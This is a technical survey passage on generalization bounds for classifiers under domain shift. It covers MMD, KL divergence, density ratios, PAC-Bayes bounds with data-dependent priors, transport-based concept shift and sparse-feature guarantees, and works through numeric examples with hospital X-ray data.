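In the shifted-interval example, the same shift gives an MMD of 0.25 with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1, 0.18 with width 1 and 0.02 with width 10. None of these values can be added to a 0-1 error to give a valid bound without further work. With width 1, the sum for the threshold at 1.2 is 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68, which is below its target error of 0.7. The Gaussian kernel generates only smooth functions, which excludes the 0-1 loss of a threshold, whatever norm we allow.

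Breitholtz and Johansson build this requirement into their MMD bound by assuming that a function with a limited norm lies above the expected loss. They say that without such a function, the bound needs another term for the mismatch, which nobody can observe.

The advantage of MMD is that samples estimate it well. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) reports an error of order 1/√n in any number of dimensions, whereas total variation and the Wasserstein distance have rates that depend on the dimension. According to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), the MMD estimate is also cheaper to compute than the alternatives in the same family. In the bound by Breitholtz and Johansson, the allowance for sampling error is

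2 · √(K/m) · ( 2 + √(ln(4/δ)) )

where K is the kernel's largest value and m is the number of inputs from each domain. With a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, this is 0.08, whether the images have 100 pixels or a million.

A small estimation error doesn't guarantee that MMD detects the shift, though. In the 70-dimensional example, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives nearly every pair of points a similarity of almost exactly 0. Moving one of the distributions by 5 units produces an MMD of about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is too small to distinguish from zero in practice. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* cites work showing that statistical tests based on MMD become worse at detecting a shift as the dimension grows. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples* (2025) finds that a related group of distances also has an error that shrinks as 1/√N in any dimension, but with a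 constant that depends on the dimension.

The estimate of MMD² is too high on average if the averages within each sample include every point's similarity to itself. Leaving those pairs out removes the bias, so errors above and below the true value balance out on average. Breitholtz and Johansson's bound uses the biased estimate and adds the allowance.

### KL and other f-divergences

The KL divergence from source to target is the average, over target inputs and labels, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

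KL(T‖S) = E_T[ ln( T(x, y) / S(x, y) ) ]

An f-divergence, also written φ-divergence, averages some other function f of the ratio over the source.

Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, prove that for a loss between 0 and 1,

| R_T(h) − R_S(h) | ≤ √( KL / 2 )

This bound can use either KL(T‖S) or KL(S‖T), whichever is smaller. It doesn't involve a hypothesis class H or a joint error, because the divergence covers the labels as well as the inputs. The divergence splits into one part for the inputs and another for the labels given the inputs, and the second part measures concept shift. For losses that are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, such as the 0-1 loss, Wang and Mao also give a version that uses only the input part plus the joint error λ.

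The direction of the KL divergence makes a large difference. Computed from the shares of pneumonia at Mount Sinai (34.2%) and NIH (1.2%) alone, the divergence is 0.88 with Mount Sinai as the target and 0.36 with NIH as the target. Including the images cannot lower either number. The KL bound therefore allows the error to change by at least √(0.36/2) = 0.43, while the total variation distance between the shares is 0.33.

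In the shifted-interval example, both directions are infinite, since each domain contains inputs that never occur in the other. Wang and Mao's second formula, √(1 − e^(−KL)), never exceeds 1. It equals 1 when the divergence is infinite, so the bound is true but vacuous. If only one domain has inputs that the other lacks, the divergence may still be finite in one direction. Suppose the source hospital treats only adults, half of the target's patients are children, and the adults at both hospitals are alike. Then KL(T‖S) is infinite, but KL(S‖T) is ln 2, or 0.69, and √(KL/2) bounds the change in error by 0.59. The error could rise by at most 0.5, the total variation, even if the software misread every child.

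These bounds can also account for what the training algorithm did with its data. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning*, bound the expected gap between target error and training error. With source data only and a loss between 0 and 1, their result is the average over the training examples of

√( ( I + KL(S‖T) ) / 2 )

where I is the mutual information between the trained classifier and one training example, that is, how much the classifier reveals about that example. A network that memorises its data has a large I. With more data, I usually shrinks and the KL term stays. Wang and Mao have a bound of the same kind, in which a mutual-information term and a KL term stand under separate roots and the first also depends on the unlabelled target inputs. Because both results average over draws of the training data, they do not cover a single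 trained model with 95% confidence, as the other bounds do.

Estimating any f-divergence directly from samples works poorly. As with two batches of X-rays, the total variation between the samples is always the maximum, and *Computational Optimal Transport* reports that other f-divergences fail in similar ways. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* gives two quantities, based on the Wasserstein distance and MMD, that can be estimated from samples. However, both are lower bounds on the total variation, and a guarantee needs an upper bound.

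For KL, a network can replace the direct comparison. Wu and colleagues use the standard identity

KL(T‖S) = max over all f of ( E_T[f] − ln E_S[e^f] )

An analyst can estimate the divergence by training a network to approximate f. But the divergence is again a maximum, so a network that is too small or stops training too soon underestimates it, as a weak domain classifier does.

### Density ratios

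Importance weighting avoids the added term by multiplying the loss on each source example by the density ratio at that input, so that images more common in the target domain than in the source count for more. Under covariate shift and overlap, the expected value of the weighted average is the target error. The average still has sampling error, which the weights magnify. Breitholtz and Johansson's importance-weighted bound multiplies the sample term by β, the largest density ratio at any input.

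In the shifted-interval example, β is infinite because the source has no inputs above 1. Suppose one source image in a hundred came from the target hospital. Between 1 and 1.2, the target is then 100 times as dense as the source, and elsewhere the ratio is at most 1, so β is 100. A less pessimistic measure is the average ratio over target inputs, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 20.8. A common rule of thumb divides the number of source examples by this average to estimate how many target examples the weighted data is equivalent to. By this rule, 10,000 source images are equivalent to about 480 target images.

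These measures belong to the family of Rényi divergences, whose order determines how much weight large ratios get. Order 1 is KL, here 0.92. Order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio, here 3.03, and infinite order is the logarithm of β, here 4.61. Breitholtz and Johansson list a 2010 bound by Cortes and colleagues that uses a Rényi divergence in this multiplicative way.

The domain classifier described earlier can estimate the ratio if it outputs probabilities. With equal batches, an input given a 90% probability of being from the target has an estimated ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The maximum ratio is much harder to estimate than a typical value. In the modified example, only 0.2% of source images lie above 1, so a batch of 200 source images has a 67% chance of containing none. Such a batch can't distinguish a ratio of 100 from an infinite one. A classifier trained on it has to extrapolate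 above 1, and its estimate may as easily be 10 as 1,000.

The table compares the distances on the example, first with no shared patients and then with 1% of the source coming from the target.

| Distance | Place in the bound | No shared patients | 1% shared | Usual fault of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the HΔH-divergence | Added, with λ | 0.2 | 0.198 | Too low if the search is incomplete |
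| Total variation | Added | 0.2 | 0.198 | Always 1 between continuous samples |
| Wasserstein | Added, times the loss's rate of change | 0.2 | 0.198 | Too high in many dimensions |
| MMD (Gaussian, width 1) | Added, times the loss's norm | 0.177 | 0.175 | Accurate, but can miss shifts |
| KL(T‖S) | Added, under a square root | Infinite | 0.92 | Too low if the search is incomplete |
| Average density ratio | Multiplies the sample term | Infinite | 20.8 | Unstable where the source is rare |
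| Largest density ratio | Multiplies the sample term | Infinite | 100 | Misses ratios outside the sample |

The shared patients barely affect the first four distances. The other three depend entirely on these patients, even though there are too few of them to change the source error by more than one percentage point. A few images can therefore determine whether a multiplicative bound exists.

### What unlabelled samples cannot show

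Every number in the table depends only on the inputs. If the target hospital reversed its labels, so that inputs below 0.5 were "yes" and the rest were "no", the table would stay the same. The learned classifier's target error would rise from 0.05 to 0.95. λ would rise from 0 to 0.8, which would raise the bound with the HΔH-divergence from 0.25 to 1.05. Both bounds are correct, but the analyst cannot determine which one applies from any number of unlabelled images.

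Reversed labels are an extreme case, but smaller changes in labeling, such as one hospital's stricter threshold for calling a shadow pneumonia, are just as undetectable without target labels. Filling in the missing labels with the model's own predictions doesn't help, because those predictions follow the rule the model learned on the source, so the estimated concept shift is about zero whatever its true value. Wang and Mao warn that wrong filled-in labels can even do harm. If the model gives zero probability to a label that occurs in the target, the KL term for the labels is infinite, even if the inputs match perfectly.

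*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) similarly describes bounds that use class-based, Wasserstein and f-divergence distances as intractable without strong assumptions about what is observable.

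## Computing a whole bound for a neural network

Breitholtz and Johansson tabulated 25 domain-adaptation bounds and found that none of the original papers reported the full value of a bound for a neural network, so they computed some themselves. They trained their networks on source data only and used unlabelled target images only to evaluate the bound. A hospital could evaluate a bound the same way in its first weeks with new software, using its own unlabelled images.

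### Narrowing 25 bounds to four

They first discarded the class-based bounds, which are intractable for neural networks. Most of the remaining bounds contain the joint error λ or a variant of it. Estimating λ with importance weights means searching for a classifier that does well in both domains, which is the learner's original problem. Assuming that λ is small doesn't help either, because nobody can test the assumption and it doesn't follow from covariate shift and overlap.

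The three remaining bounds were a 2010 bound by Cortes and colleagues that weights the source examples by the density ratio, a 2012 bound that adds an integral probability metric, and a 2016 PAC-Bayes bound by Germain and colleagues. The first two use measures of the richness of H that nobody can compute for a neural network, and replacing those measures with the VC dimension usually gives an uninformative bound. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore kept the shift terms of these two and rebuilt the rest with PAC-Bayes, using MMD as the integral probability metric. They also included a 2013 bound by Germain and colleagues that needs target labels, and supplied the labels to see how it would behave.

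All four bounds limit the average error of networks drawn at random from the posterior. The importance-weighted bound is

target error ≤ (1/t) · weighted source error + β · ( KL + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2t(1 − t)m )

Here β is the largest density ratio, m is the number of source examples used to evaluate the bound, KL is the divergence between posterior and prior, and t is a trade-off parameter between 0 and 1. The weighted source error counts each mistake in proportion to the density ratio at that input. β appears because the PAC-Bayes theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1. The weighted loss can be as high as β, so the proof divides it by β, applies the theorem and multiplies the result by β.

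The MMD bound has the same form with ordinary source error and without β, but adds the MMD and its allowance for sampling error.

The two bounds by Germain and colleagues start from the identity that the average error of two networks drawn from the posterior is half the rate at which they disagree plus the rate at which both are wrong. Disagreement on the target can be estimated from unlabelled images, so only the rate of shared mistakes has to be bounded using source data. The multiplicative bound multiplies the source rate of shared mistakes, and most of the KL term, by β. The additive bound starts from the source error and adds half the change in disagreement from source to target and the whole change in the rate of shared mistakes, which can't be measured without target labels.

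### What the density ratio does to the sample term

With m = 50,000, t = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the importance-weighted bound is twice the weighted source error plus 2β(KL + 3)/50,000.

| KL | Sample term, no shift (β = 1) | Sample term, β = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.045 |

With a KL of 5,000, the shift makes a usable bound vacuous, even if the network makes no mistakes. Reducing the 2.2 back to 0.2 would take 550,000 examples. With a KL of 100, the same shift adds only about 0.04.

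A KL of 5,000 is easy to reach. Breitholtz and Johansson use normal distributions with the same variance for the prior and posterior over the weights, so the KL is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. One of their networks has about 977,000 weights. At a variance of 0.03, which they use for several results, a typical change of 0.018 per weight gives a KL of 5,000. For a KL of 100, the typical change has to be about 0.0025. Training from a random starting point moves the weights much further than that within a few passes over the data. A larger variance also lowers the KL, but then networks drawn from the posterior make more mistakes.

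The choice of t also matters. If the weighted source error is 0.05 and the KL is 100, the bound with β = 11 is 0.145 at t = 0.5 and 0.125 at t = 0.7. Breitholtz and Johansson tried seven values of t, five of them 0.1 or lower and the other two 0.5 and 0.99. The five small values could never give the tightest bound, because both terms are larger below t = 0.5 than at 0.5. At 0.99 the KL term is 25 times what it is at 0.5. Their importance-weighted and MMD bounds were therefore mostly at least twice the source error, and trying a few values between 0.5 and 0.99 would have tightened them with very little extra computation.

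### Learning the prior from part of the data

A PAC-Bayes bound is valid as long as the prior doesn't depend on the examples used to evaluate it. The prior can depend on other examples. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, found that a prior learned from some of the training data can make the difference between a vacuous and a non-vacuous bound, and obtained non-vacuous bounds in this way on two standard sets of small images. Breitholtz and Johansson follow the same recipe:

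1. Split the source data at random into a part for the prior, say 30%, and a part for evaluating the bound.
2. Start a network from random weights and train it for one epoch (one pass) on the first part. The resulting weights are the centre of the prior.
3. Continue training from there on all the source data, for up to five epochs. These weights are the centre of the posterior.
4. Compute the KL from the distance between the two centres.
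5. Measure the source error on the second part only, and use its size as m.

The posterior may use all the data because the theorem holds for every posterior at once. Most of the movement away from random weights happens in step 2, and the KL measures only the movement in step 3. Using 30% of the 50,000 examples for the prior reduces m, which raises the 0.045 in the table to 0.065.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) objects that a bound whose prior was trained on part of the data may explain little. The network at the centre of the prior was not trained on the second part of the data, so one can bound its error by testing it on that part and applying Hoeffding's inequality. If the PAC-Bayes bound is no tighter than this simpler one, it only confirms that the prior already had a low error.

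This is a fair objection if the aim is to explain why networks generalize. For someone who wants a guarantee, the simple test has a practical appeal because it may give a tighter bound. Under shift, the test uses the weighted loss, which lies between 0 and β, so Hoeffding's margin is also multiplied by β. For a single network tested on 50,000 fresh source examples with β = 11, the margin is 0.06. With a weighted error of 0.05, the bound is 0.11, compared with 0.125 for the PAC-Bayes bound at a KL of 100 and a well-chosen t. The test bound also covers the network that the hospital would run, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound covers an average over random networks.

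*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* later gave computable bounds for trained networks without randomising or compressing them. The method splits the data space into K regions. If K grows as the square root of the sample size n, the bound's margin shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. These bounds assume no shift, and combining them with importance weights would again mean dividing the loss by β and multiplying the margin by β.

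### Two tasks with a known density ratio

Breitholtz and Johansson built both tasks so that covariate shift and overlap hold and the density ratios follow from the design.

In the first task, the network has to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. The images come from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, which blends the same kind of digits with patches of colour photographs. In the source, 1/12 of the zeros come from MNIST-M, 2/12 of the ones, and so on up to 10/12 of the nines. The target contains the remaining images. Zeros on photographic backgrounds make up 11/12 of the zeros in the target and 1/12 in the source, which gives the largest ratio of 11.

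In this design, photographic backgrounds are more common among the high digits in the source and among the low digits in the target. A classifier that ignored the digit and answered "high" whenever it saw such a background would have an error of 29% on the source and 71% on the target. Its weighted source error would also be 71%, so the importance-weighted bound would reveal this failure without any target labels.

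The second task uses two public collections of chest X-rays. The source is all of CheXpert plus 20% of ChestX-ray14, about 246,000 images in total, and the target is the other 80% of ChestX-ray14, about 90,000 images. The network predicts whether an image has no finding. Most runs use images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The largest density ratio is again about 11.

In this task every CheXpert image has a weight of zero, because none occur in the target. The weighted source error is therefore the error on the 22,424 source images from ChestX-ray14, which are labelled images from the target distribution. A network trained on CheXpert alone and tested on these images would have a margin of error below 0.01 at 95% confidence, with no need for a prior or a density ratio. This makes the task much easier than its description suggests. It also avoids differences in how teams label images, because all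 the labels that count come from the target's own collection.

### What the four bounds gave

The team used a small convolutional network (LeNet-5), the fully connected network with 977,000 weights, and ResNet50, a much larger network. They repeated most runs with five random seeds.

All four bounds were above 1 on both tasks without data-dependent priors, but some became non-vacuous with them. The additive bound was the lowest overall, followed closely by the importance-weighted bound.

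| Bound | What it needs from the target | What keeps it high once the KL is small |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Labels | The change in shared mistakes |
| Importance-weighted | The density ratio at each source input | The weighted source error |
| Multiplicative | Unlabelled inputs and the largest density ratio | The source mistakes, multiplied by β |
| MMD | Unlabelled inputs | The MMD between the two sets of images |

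The additive bound's lead means little in practice. By the identity above, the target error equals the source error plus half the change in disagreement plus the change in shared mistakes. If the posterior is narrow, the sampled networks hardly ever disagree, so the change in shared mistakes is nearly the whole difference between source and target error. The bound is tight because this term is computed from target labels, which already determine the target error. Breitholtz and Johansson say that the term can dominate the bound and that their result is unsurprising given its use of target labels.

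The multiplicative bound applies the largest ratio, 11, to every mistake. If two networks from the posterior are both wrong on 5% of source images, this contributes at least 0.55 to the bound. The importance-weighted bound uses a weight of 11 only for mistakes on images that are 11 times as common in the target as in the source, and smaller weights for the rest.

The MMD between the raw images was large, and training can't reduce it because it doesn't depend on the network. The bound's condition is also too weak, because it only requires some function in the kernel's set to lie above the expected loss. The formula then uses the average loss on the source instead of the average of that function. In the earlier example, the source is on [0.4, 0.5] and the target on [0.5, 0.6], and a classifier with its threshold at 0.6 is always right on the source and always wrong on the target. A Gaussian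 kernel of width 1, scaled up by 2%, generates a function of norm 1 that stays between 1 and 1.01 on both domains, so the condition holds. The MMD is 0.1, so with enough data the formula gives 0.1, while the true error is 1. The proof works only if the expected loss itself belongs to the set.

The reported values are also not strict guarantees, because Breitholtz and Johansson estimate the average over the posterior from five pairs of sampled networks and don't adjust the MMD for sampling error. They also assume the importance weights are known exactly, which is possible only in a constructed task, and warn that even a small error in the weights could change the bound a great deal.

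The bounds did not help decide when to stop training. The weights move away from the prior during training and the KL divergence grows, so the bound reaches its lowest value and rises again at a point largely unrelated to target error. The networks with the lowest bound were not the ones with the lowest target error, although the two were closer for larger networks. The bounds looked more useful for choosing between the three architectures, since they were lower for the ones that did better on the target. But three architectures are too few to rely on, and Breitholtz and Johansson call the evidence inconclusive. When they gave ResNet50 larger X-rays, its error fell but the bound did not consistently fall with it.

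They recommend the importance-weighted bound with a data-dependent prior wherever overlap holds. Overlap holds by definition when the target is a subgroup of the source, such as the women among all patients. Elsewhere it often fails, as it does in many standard benchmarks, including the one that trains on photographed house numbers and tests on handwritten digits. Even small shifts can undermine it when there are many features. If the target differs from the source by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, the largest density ratio is infinite and the average ratio over target inputs is e^10, or about 22,000. By the rule of thumb for effective sample size, 10,000 source examples would then be worth less than one target example.

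Other bounds for a single fixed network, such as Rosenfeld and Garg's and the more recent *ODD* (2025), use a critic and need neither a prior nor a density ratio. They are discussed later.

### Concept shift along a transport plan

All the computed bounds above assume covariate shift. Chen and Xia drop that assumption and estimate a separate term for the change in labels.

The older concept-shift term, as in the bound by Zhao and colleagues, has no definite value where the domains' inputs don't overlap. In the shifted-interval example, the source lies on [0, 1] and the target on [0.2, 1.2]. The source data don't determine a source rule above 1, where a fifth of the target lies, and the target data don't determine a target rule below 0.2, where a fifth of the source lies. Depending on how one fills in the missing labels, the term can be anything from 0 to 0.2, even with unlimited data from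 both domains.

Chen and Xia instead compare labels along a transport plan, a rule for moving the source distribution onto the target at the lowest average distance. The plan pairs every source input with one or more target inputs, all of which exist in the data. For each pair, they take the Wasserstein distance between the label distributions at the two points. The concept shift is the average of these distances over the plan.

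The cheapest plan may not be unique. In the example, moving every input 0.2 to the right costs 0.2 on average. Leaving the shared inputs in place and carrying those below 0.2 a distance of 1 costs the same. Chen and Xia therefore add a small penalty that favours spread-out plans, a method known as entropic optimal transport, and this makes the best plan unique. The bound is

target error ≤ source error + L_h · L_out · covariate shift + L_lab · concept shift

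The covariate shift is the cost of the plan, including the penalty. L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with its input, and L_out and L_lab limit how fast the loss changes with the output and the true label, respectively.

In the example, with the penalty close to zero, the covariate shift is 0.2. The concept shift is also 0.2, although the correct threshold is 0.5 in both domains. A fifth of the inputs have to cross the threshold between source and target, so a fifth of the pairs match a "no" with a "yes". The new concept-shift term is well defined, but it isn't zero under pure covariate shift, and here it equals the worst case of the old one. The two definitions are guaranteed to agree only when the input distributions are the same.

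A classifier with a hard threshold has no finite L_h. Suppose instead that the output rises linearly from 0 to 1 between 0.25 and 0.75, and that the loss is the absolute difference between output and label. Then L_h is 2, the other two constants are 1, and the error is 0.125 in both domains. The bound is 0.125 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.725.

### Estimating both shifts from samples

The plug-in estimate of the transport cost is far too high when the data have many dimensions. To correct it, Chen and Xia split each domain's sample into two halves. They compute the squared distance between source and target halves, then subtract the squared distance between two halves of the same domain, which is due only to sampling noise. For example, if halves from the same domain are 10 apart and halves from different domains are 11.2 apart, the corrected distance is √(125 − 100), or about 5. In their tests on 70-dimensional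 normal distributions, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance, while the plug-in estimate was far above it.

They also prove that the estimate converges, but only above a sample size that the theorem doesn't specify. The number of examples required by the underlying lemma grows faster than (1/a)^(d + 2), where a is the accuracy and d is the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions and an accuracy of 0.1, that is more than 10^22 times a constant. The evidence that the estimator works at realistic sample sizes is therefore experimental.

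Concept shift is estimated as the average distance between the observed labels of paired examples. Random label noise inflates this estimate, which loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. Chen and Xia tested this on artificial data with a true concept shift of 1. The estimate was too high by 0.04 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, by 0.14 at 0.5, and by 0.49 at 1. At a standard deviation of 10, the estimate was about 11. Noise also inflates the estimate for class labels. If radiologists at two identical hospitals each label 10% of images wrongly at random, two similar images get different labels 18% of the time, so the estimated concept shift is 0.18 although nothing has shifted.

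### Enzymes, coloured digits and drawings

The first real test uses data from a public competition to predict how much heat enzymes can withstand. The data cover about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families, and each family is a domain. Chen and Xia took the 60 families with the lowest error before training as the source and each of the other 120 as a target. They trained a small network on 20 input features and could calculate a limit on how fast its output changes with its inputs. Across the targets, the bounds were mostly just above the measured errors. Concept shift contributed most to the bounds, which would explain why thousands of competitors struggled to predict new families. But the average family has only about 50 mutations, and the corrected distance requires splitting each sample in half, so many estimates rest on about 25 points in 20 dimensions.

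The other two tests apply the bound to the features that a network extracts, because it is hard to find an upper limit on how fast a large network's output changes with the raw image. The classifier is then only the last, linear layer, for which the limit has an exact formula.

In ColoredMNIST, each digit's colour is correlated with its label, and the correlation differs between domains. The bound followed the test error closely throughout training. For one network trained in the ordinary way, with the domain where colour and label mostly disagree as the target, Chen and Xia report a covariate shift of about 0.5 and a concept shift of about 1.45. If each label is written as a vector such as (1, 0), different labels are 2 apart, so a concept shift of 1.45 means that about 72% of paired images have different labels. Pairing images by colour alone would give a similar figure of 78%, because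 colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of images in the two sources but only 10% in the target. The network's features therefore apparently record colour more than shape, and the concept-shift term reflects this.

On PACS, with ResNet-50 and 2,048 features, the bound was much looser. It still rose and fell with the test error within each run, so it could help compare stages of training, but its value was not a useful limit on the error. This is probably because a bound of this kind multiplies the largest possible change in output in any direction by the full transport distance, and there are far more directions here than in the other two tasks.

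The computation took between 7 and 15 seconds with 10,000 examples from each domain. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.2 increased the concept-shift estimate for ColoredMNIST by only about 3%.

All three tests used labelled target data, which are enough to measure the target error directly. The method can therefore explain a failure after it happens. A hospital can use it to find out whether its software does badly because the images look different or because similar images have different labels. New labels would help with the second problem more than a new scanner would. The method doesn't predict how the software will do at a hospital that has supplied no data.

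### A number without target data

When a domain has no data, at least one term in the bound has to be assumed, such as the target's distance from the source mixture in the bound by Yeom and colleagues or the curvature in the one by Wang and colleagues.

The closest thing to a computed value for a whole bound comes from electricity forecasting. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, study recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and update an internal state. Their network reads 96 hours of a Californian building's electricity use and predicts the next 24. They treat a new domain as the old one with a disturbance added to the inputs, and the analyst chooses r, the maximum size of the disturbance.

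To find out how much damage such a disturbance can do, they record the network's internal states and fit a linear model that predicts each state from the previous state and the current input. Control engineers have a standard measure of how strongly a linear system can amplify a disturbance in the worst case. Call this gain g. The change in the network's last internal state is then at most g · r, and

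change in expected loss ≤ L · ( c + G · √w · g · r )

where c is the most that the correct answers can change, G limits how fast the output changes with the internal states, w is the number of states the output depends on, and L limits how fast the loss changes. This is the version that the proof supports. The printed corollary has a misplaced bracket and multiplies c by g · r as well. For the squared error, which has no finite L, they derive a similar formula.

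Termehchi and colleagues added three kinds of disturbance to the test data, with sizes from 0.08 to 2.55 kilowatts per hourly reading. The root mean squared forecasting error rose by 0.05 kilowatts at the smallest size and by 2.7 kilowatts at the largest. The bound stayed above the measured change in loss in every case. It was tightest when every reading changed by the full amount, and looser for random disturbances, which are usually smaller than the maximum.

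Termehchi and colleagues compared this bound with the one in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022), which limits the worst risk over all distributions within a given Hellinger distance (an f-divergence) of the training distribution. The older method requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it gives a bound only up to a certain distance, which in this task corresponded to a disturbance of about 0.35 kilowatts. Below that, the newer bound was considerably tighter. The comparison depends partly on a further approximation, because the older method needs the data distribution and they replaced it with a fitted mixture of Gaussians.

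The newer bound is also incomplete, because the gain g belongs to the linear model that approximates the network and no term covers the difference between the two. The inequality is therefore proven only for the linear model, although it was observed to hold for the network. The "unseen domains" were readings from the same building with artificial noise added. Another building could have a different daily pattern or use ten times as much power, and an analyst with no readings from it has no way to choose r.

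## Finding out why a bound is loose

In the shifted-interval example, Ben-David and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of 0.25 for a classifier whose target error is 0.05. The gap may come from inequalities in the proof that are looser than necessary, in which case a better proof would lower the bound. Or the analyst may know too little about the target, in which case only more data or a stronger assumption would help.

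A bound can be loose because of its proof or because the analyst lacks information about the target. The analyst has the source data, the target inputs without labels, and any assumptions about the target labels. Usually many different targets fit this information. A valid bound has to hold for all of them, so it can't be lower than the classifier's largest error across them. The gap between this floor and the classifier's error on the actual target comes from missing information, and any slack above the floor comes from the proof.

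In the example, the source is uniform on [0, 1], the target is uniform on [0.2, 1.2], and enough source data show that the correct source threshold is 0.5. If the analyst assumes that a single threshold is correct in both domains, only one target fits. The floor is then 0.05, and the remaining 0.20 of the bound is all proof slack. If the analyst instead assumes only covariate shift, the labels of inputs between 1 and 1.2 are unknown, because the source has no inputs there. These inputs make up 20% of the target, and the classifier labels them all "yes". If the correct label is "no", the classifier's target error is 0.25, which is therefore the floor. The joint error λ can then be as high as 0.2, which raises the theorem's bound to 0.45. If the actual target error is 0.05, the bound exceeds it by 0.40, of which 0.20 is unavoidable under this assumption and the rest is proof slack.

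### Slack from the proof

The HΔH-divergence is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers in H, and the pair that attains it may be unrelated to the classifier in use. One can test for this by finding that pair and measuring its source errors. In the example, the thresholds 0 and 0.2 attain the maximum, with source errors of 0.5 and 0.3. Under the single-threshold assumption, the source labels rule out both as the correct rule, so the 0.2 that this pair adds is proof slack.

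Requiring one member of the pair to be the classifier in use may not be enough. The worst partner for the learned threshold of 0.45 is the threshold 1.2. The two disagree on 75% of target inputs and 55% of source inputs, so the difference is still 0.2. But the threshold 1.2 classifies every source input as "no", which is wrong for half of them.

Each triangle inequality in the proof can also add slack. With no shift and a best classifier that errs on 10% of inputs, the theorem bounds that classifier's target error at 30%, three times its true value. Mansour and colleagues add that a factor of 3 is most likely when H contains no good approximation of the correct rule. To test for this slack, one can compute the whole bound with a second labelled sample from the source in place of the target. Because the true shift is then zero, anything above the source error and the sample term comes from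 the stacked inequalities or from error in estimating the distance. The spread term ε in the mixture bound adds the same kind of slack.

Changes in irrelevant inputs are a further cause, and often the largest one for images.

### The red pixel

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a hypothetical network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos in which the top-left pixel happens to be red. In the new photos, that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects the network to fail, but no standard theorem rules out failure.

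We can compute the bound for a version with two binary features. Feature 1 is the label, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both domains. Feature 2 is the pixel, which is always 0 in the source and always 1 in the target. A classifier that outputs feature 1 has zero error on both domains.

Let H contain only the rules that use at most one feature: "feature 1", "feature 2", their opposites and the two constants. The rules "always 0" and "feature 2" agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so half the HΔH-divergence is 1. λ is 0 because "feature 1" is always right. The bound is

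0 + 1 + 0 = 1

which is vacuous. Yet "feature 1" is the only one of the six rules that fits the source data. If the correct rule is in H, the floor is 0 and all of the slack comes from the proof.

One test for this cause is to remove the features that the classifier does not use and estimate the distance again. Without feature 2, the two domains are identical and the distance is 0. A large drop shows that the distance came mostly from features that the classifier ignores. The smaller distance gives a valid bound only if the correct rule ignores those features too.

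### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues turn that condition into a theorem. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n input features. Assume that some k-sparse rule f gives the correct label in both domains, and let d be the VC dimension of the rules available on any k features. Take a number of training examples proportional to

(d + k · ln n) / ε

times a logarithmic factor that depends on ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse classifier h that makes no mistakes on those examples has an error of at most ε on the source. It also has an error of at most ε on any target where the features used by h or f have the same joint distribution as in the source. All other features can change in any way.

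The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, and there are at most 2k of these. If these features have the same joint distribution in both domains, h and f disagree equally often in both. The ordinary theorem for a single distribution bounds the disagreement on the source, so the same bound holds on the unseen domain without a distance term.

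The term k · ln n accounts for the search for the right features, and it is small. For linear rules that use 10 features out of a million, the paper's formula limits the VC dimension to about 1,430, compared with a VC dimension of 1,000,001 for linear rules that use all the features.

In the red-pixel example with k = 1, both h and f are "feature 1", whose distribution does not change. The theorem therefore guarantees a target error of at most ε, whereas the HΔH bound was 1. With k = 2, the learner could also choose the exclusive-or of the features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This rule makes no mistakes on the source, where feature 2 is always 0, but is wrong on every target input. This does not contradict the theorem, because the exclusive-or uses feature 2, whose distribution changes.

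An analyst can list the features that h uses, but not those that the correct rule f uses. The condition is therefore partly an assumption about f, and unlabelled target data can't confirm it.

A second version of the theorem allows the relevant features to shift somewhat. It requires that any set of values with a target probability of at least ε has a source probability of at least r times its target probability. The number of examples needed grows by a factor of about 1/r. This is similar to bounds that multiply the sample term by the largest density ratio, but it ignores irrelevant features and rare inputs. In the shifted-interval example, the largest density ratio is infinite, while r is 0.5 for ε = 0.4. For ε of 0.2 or less, r is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

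When no rule in the class is always right, the guarantee becomes

target error ≤ (opt + λ) / r + ε

where opt is the lowest source error in the class. With no shift and a best classifier that errs on 10% of inputs, this is again 30% plus ε. The theorem removes the slack from irrelevant inputs but keeps the stacked triangle inequality.

The guarantee also depends on how one describes the inputs. Aaronson and colleagues connect this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green until some date and blue afterwards. Someone who thinks in terms of grue needs a date to define "green". Similarly, if a data set's two columns are the exclusive-or of features 1 and 2 and feature 2 itself, the exclusive-or becomes the 1-sparse rule and feature 1 depends on both columns. A version of the theorem for rules that depend on a k-dimensional projection of the inputs avoids this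 problem, but its VC dimension grows in proportion to n, not ln n.

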